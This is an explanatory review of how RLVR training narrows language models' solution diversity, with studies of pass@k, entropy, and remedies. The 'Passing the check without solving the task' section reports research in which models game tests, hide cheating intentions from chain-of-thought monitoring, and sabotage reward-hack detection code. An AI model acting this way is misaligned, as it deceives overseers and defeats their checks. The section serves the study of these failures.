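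Researchers often track this narrowing through entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is highest when a model spreads probability evenly and zero when it always gives the same answer. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in this number during training. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives a general version of a law that Cui and colleagues had proposed in 2025:

average reward = b − a × eᴴ

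Reward therefore rises as entropy falls, to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero. But it matters which entropy one measures, because a model can vary its wording more while using fewer methods. In one of Liu's simulations, the entropy over strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while the entropy over tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Much of the loss may come after pass@1 has nearly stopped improving. Suqin Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026). Averaged over two hard tests, OlympiadBench and Minerva, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% during the last 15 passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

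A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on it cannot extend the reasoning boundary, but it can still narrow the model's output. Suqin Yuan's team calls this overtraining. To see whether overtraining hides real gains, the team followed 976 problems from three tests, including 265 that the base model failed in all 256 attempts.

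| | Solved after RL | Not solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the base model | 559 | 152 |
| Not solved by the base model | 38 | 227 |

After RL, the model solved 38 problems that the base model had failed, but it no longer solved 152 others that the base model had solved. The model solved 134 of the base model's 265 failed problems at one or more of the six checkpoints the team tested, but it did not keep most of these gains.

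Some of the changes are due to chance. But if a problem's chance of success stayed the same and the model solved it five times across the two sets of 256 attempts, all five successes would fall in one particular set only about 3% of the time. Three of the 38 gains had at least five correct answers after RL, while 32 of the 152 losses had at least five before it. The evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learned to solve new ones.

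The team's other experiment gives better evidence that RL can extend the boundary. They trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, giving each wrong answer a reward of −1 so that the model moved away from it. Pass@256 on hard tests then rose above the base model's, whereas training on problems the model had solved more often lowered it.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looked for losses among borderline problems, which the base model solved less than 10% of the time but had a better than 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. GRPO cut pass@256 by 39 points on these problems, but only from 69.1% to 68.3% on the full Omni-MATH test. The 39-point figure is doubtful because Zhou counts 654 lost problems among the borderline ones but only 201 among all problems. A simpler comparison supports the overtraining account. In single runs,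 stopping after 300 steps instead of 1,000 gave the same pass@1 (25.0%) and a higher pass@256 (70.2% instead of 68.4%).

### Losing the opening step

In the Countdown number game, a program can list every valid solution. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses this to measure how many solutions RL removes and where in the answer the loss occurs. Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and also tested a published GRPO run. The last column shows the average share of each problem's valid solutions that the model found.

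| Training run | Step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO | 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

A solution needs an opening, such as "4 ×", and a correct continuation:

chance of solving through an opening = chance of choosing it × chance of finishing from it

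Zhou and Li gave the PPO model the opening to find out which factor had fallen. At step 275, the model completed a solution of the chosen kind in 1.8% of attempts without the opening and 21.2% with it, compared with 11.3% at step 50 with the same help. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions, but it now rarely started them on its own. It had used 28 of the openings at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these 28 openings, it finished 52.9% of the solutions, slightly more than the 47.5% at step 50.

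A supplied opening is also a hint, since the researchers chose only openings that could lead to the target. In Countdown, the model writes only 6–10 tokens after the opening, so it has few chances to make a later mistake. Later steps matter more in ordinary mathematics. When RL-trained models were given first calculations that only the base model had tried, they reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500.

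Blending the final model's later layers with their weights from step 50 raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2%. Pass@1 also rose, from 27.8% to 30.5%, but that difference could be chance. Drawing half of the attempts from the step-50 model raised the share of solutions found by 10 points but cut pass@1 by 11.7 points. Asking the model to use a different method barely helped.

RL does not always cause this loss. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, RL raised average pass@1 on six tests from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the first calculations in its solutions stayed almost as varied as before. In a Qwen model of the same size, pass@64 barely changed and the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%. OLMo had gone through supervised and preference training before RL, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the result to that training.

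### When every gain has a cost

Liu gives exact conditions under which RL cannot raise pass@1 without making the model worse at some problem. In this theory, a model has a fixed set of strategies that it uses on all problems. If w_j is the chance of choosing strategy j and q_xj is the chance that this strategy solves problem x, then the chance of solving x is

p_x = Σ w_j × q_xj

RL changes only the choice of strategy. After training for a time τ, w_j is proportional to its original value × exp(τ × f_j), where f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems. Suppose algebra always solves three of four problems and never the fourth, while listing cases solves only the fourth. The table compares a model that uses each strategy half the time with one that uses algebra 90% of the time after RL.

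| Attempts | 50% algebra | 90% algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.3% |

Every gain on one problem comes with a loss on another if and only if each problem can be given a positive weight y_x such that the total Σ y_x × q_xj is the same for every strategy j. In the example, weights of 1, 1, 1 and 3 give both strategies a total of 3. Such weights always exist if, for each strategy, there is a problem on which only that strategy works.

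Even when each strategy is the best at some problem, shifting probability between strategies can improve performance on some problems without reducing it on any. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each best on a different one of three problems. One strategy solves its own problem every time and each of the other two problems 96% of the time. Shifting probability to it from the right mix of the other two strategies leaves performance on one problem unchanged and improves it on the other two.

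If it also holds that only strategies with below-average overall success can solve the base model's hardest problems, the base model will overtake the trained one when the number of attempts, k, is large. Without this condition, the trained model can get worse at some problem and still stay ahead at every k.

Liu's conclusion that RL cannot widen a model's reasoning frontier depends on the assumption that each strategy's success rate is fixed. In Countdown, however, RL made the model better at finishing from the same opening, which amounts to raising that success rate. Liu trained no language model and did not test whether real ones meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem explains why a trade-off can occur, but does not prove that RL always involves one.

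### Training for variety

Several remedies reduce training on problems the model already solves. F-GRPO multiplies each answer's advantage by

(1 − share of right answers in the group)^γ

With γ = 0.5, a group with one right answer in eight keeps 94% of its training signal, while a group with seven keeps 35%. Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, samples eight answers to each problem from the base model. If all are wrong, it replaces RL on that problem with a penalty for drifting from the base model. Suqin Yuan's team proposes Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to problems with no right answer in eight and skips those with four or more. The table compares each method with ordinary GRPO.

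| Method | Test | Pass@1, GRPO → remedy | Pass@256, GRPO → remedy | Pass@256, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-GRPO | Six mathematics tests | 37.3% → 38.6% | 64.1% → 70.3% | 70.5% |
| Base Anchoring | Omni-MATH | 25.1% → 29.0% | 68.3% → 73.0% | 69.1% |
| Boundary Gating | MATH500 | 77.5% → 75.6% | 93.0% → 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Boundary Gating | AIME 2025 | 10.8% → 9.9% | 46.7% → 63.3% | 53.3% |

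F-GRPO has the broadest support. Across three models and three RL algorithms, it never lowered average pass@1 in mathematics, though it lowered pass@1 on some individual tests. In the Qwen model above, it only restored pass@256 to about the base model's level. Like GRPO, it cannot learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. Boundary Gating lowers pass@1 by about one to two points in the table, and its ten-point lead over the base model on AIME amounts to three problems in one training run.

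Another approach rewards a set of answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write three different answers after one chain of thought, and it earned one point for each valid answer. On a medical test, where several diagnoses may fit the symptoms, the coverage score rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%. On questions with missing information, first-answer accuracy stayed at 19%.

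On programming problems, first-answer accuracy (pass@1) rose from 29% to 49%, so the effect depends on the task. Some of this gain came from the prompt, because the model trained on single answers scored 35% when asked for three. The programs were also less varied than they appear from the counts, because Puri and colleagues counted programs as different if their syntax differed. In their printed example, two of the three programs use the same method.

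### Guessing and overconfidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is never worse, even when p is tiny. GRPO's baseline doesn't change this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" receive the same advantage.

A penalty of c for a wrong answer would change the incentive. The expected reward for guessing would become p − c × (1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% confidence for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

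Damani and colleagues (2025) instead reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. The model states a confidence q with its answer and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². At p = 0.3, an honest model earns 0.09 on average, while one that claims certainty loses 0.4. Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing its most likely answer.

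Puri and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary RLVR. The calibration error below is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy, RLVR → calibration reward | Calibration error, RLVR → calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 50% → 55% | 0.34 → 0.02 |
| Questions with missing information | 19% → 17% | 0.48 → 0.13 |
| Programming | 29% → 27% | 0.56 → 0.53 |

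The reward greatly improved calibration on two of the three tasks, with little effect on accuracy, but the model stayed badly overconfident on programming. Asking for several answers brought back some overconfidence on the questions with missing information, because the model tended to make its confidences add up to 1 even when all its answers were probably wrong.

Tests on unanswerable questions suggest that training for reasoning can make models less likely to abstain. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average. But the main comparisons used models trained to imitate other models' chains of thought, so the result does not isolate the effect of RL.

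### Passing the check without solving the task

A model can also earn the reward without doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned during RL to make tests pass without writing working code. The model often stated this plan openly in its chain of thought. When the researchers strongly penalised such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat, so signs of bad reasoning can disappear without the reasoning getting better.

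Learning to cheat on tasks can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also developed behaviours they had not trained. It became more likely to cooperate with malicious requests and to reason about harmful goals, and when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

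Ordinary safety training with RLHF improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better, removing most of the wider misbehaviour even though the model continued to cheat. The researchers suggest that, without being told this, the model had learned to associate cheating with general misalignment.

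The experiment made cheating unusually likely, so it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. The effect also doesn't require RL. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues found that training models to imitate mostly harmless examples of cheating also led to wider misbehaviour. But RL can find and reinforce a cheat that no developer put into the training data. Training for ability then makes behaviour worse, which is the reverse of the alignment tax.

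### Forgetting under reinforcement learning and imitation

Training on hard problems can enable a model to solve new problems while making it worse at easier ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, split a set of mathematics problems by difficulty and trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different parts. The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps.

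| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, but it improved on the starting model by only about a point or less. When Nguyen and colleagues continued this training to 2,048 steps, the model kept improving on problems the starting model had never solved. But it got worse at easier ones, and pass@128 over all problems fell. They suggest this is why long RL runs look better on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has less ability to lose.

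One proposed explanation for the slow progress on hard problems is primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on what the model learned first. In a small image-recognition experiment, RL narrowed what a pretrained network could recognise, but it did not narrow a network that started from random parameters. Language models changed little under RL. A linear approximation around the starting model closely predicted four RL-trained models, with a KL divergence of 0.04–0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by imitation. The imitation runs used different data, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone.

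*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares RL and supervised fine-tuning more directly. When the two reached similar performance on a new task, RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. Like Huan and colleagues, Shenfeld's team attributes RL's advantage to learning from the model's own answers.

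This finding is compatible with the loss of rare solutions, because losing them barely raises the KL divergence. If training removes an answer with a probability of 1% and spreads that probability proportionally over the other answers, the KL divergence is only 0.01. But if this was the only correct answer, pass@256 on the problem falls from 92% to zero. A model can therefore stay close to its original version, keep its average scores on old tasks and still lose many solutions it used to find occasionally.
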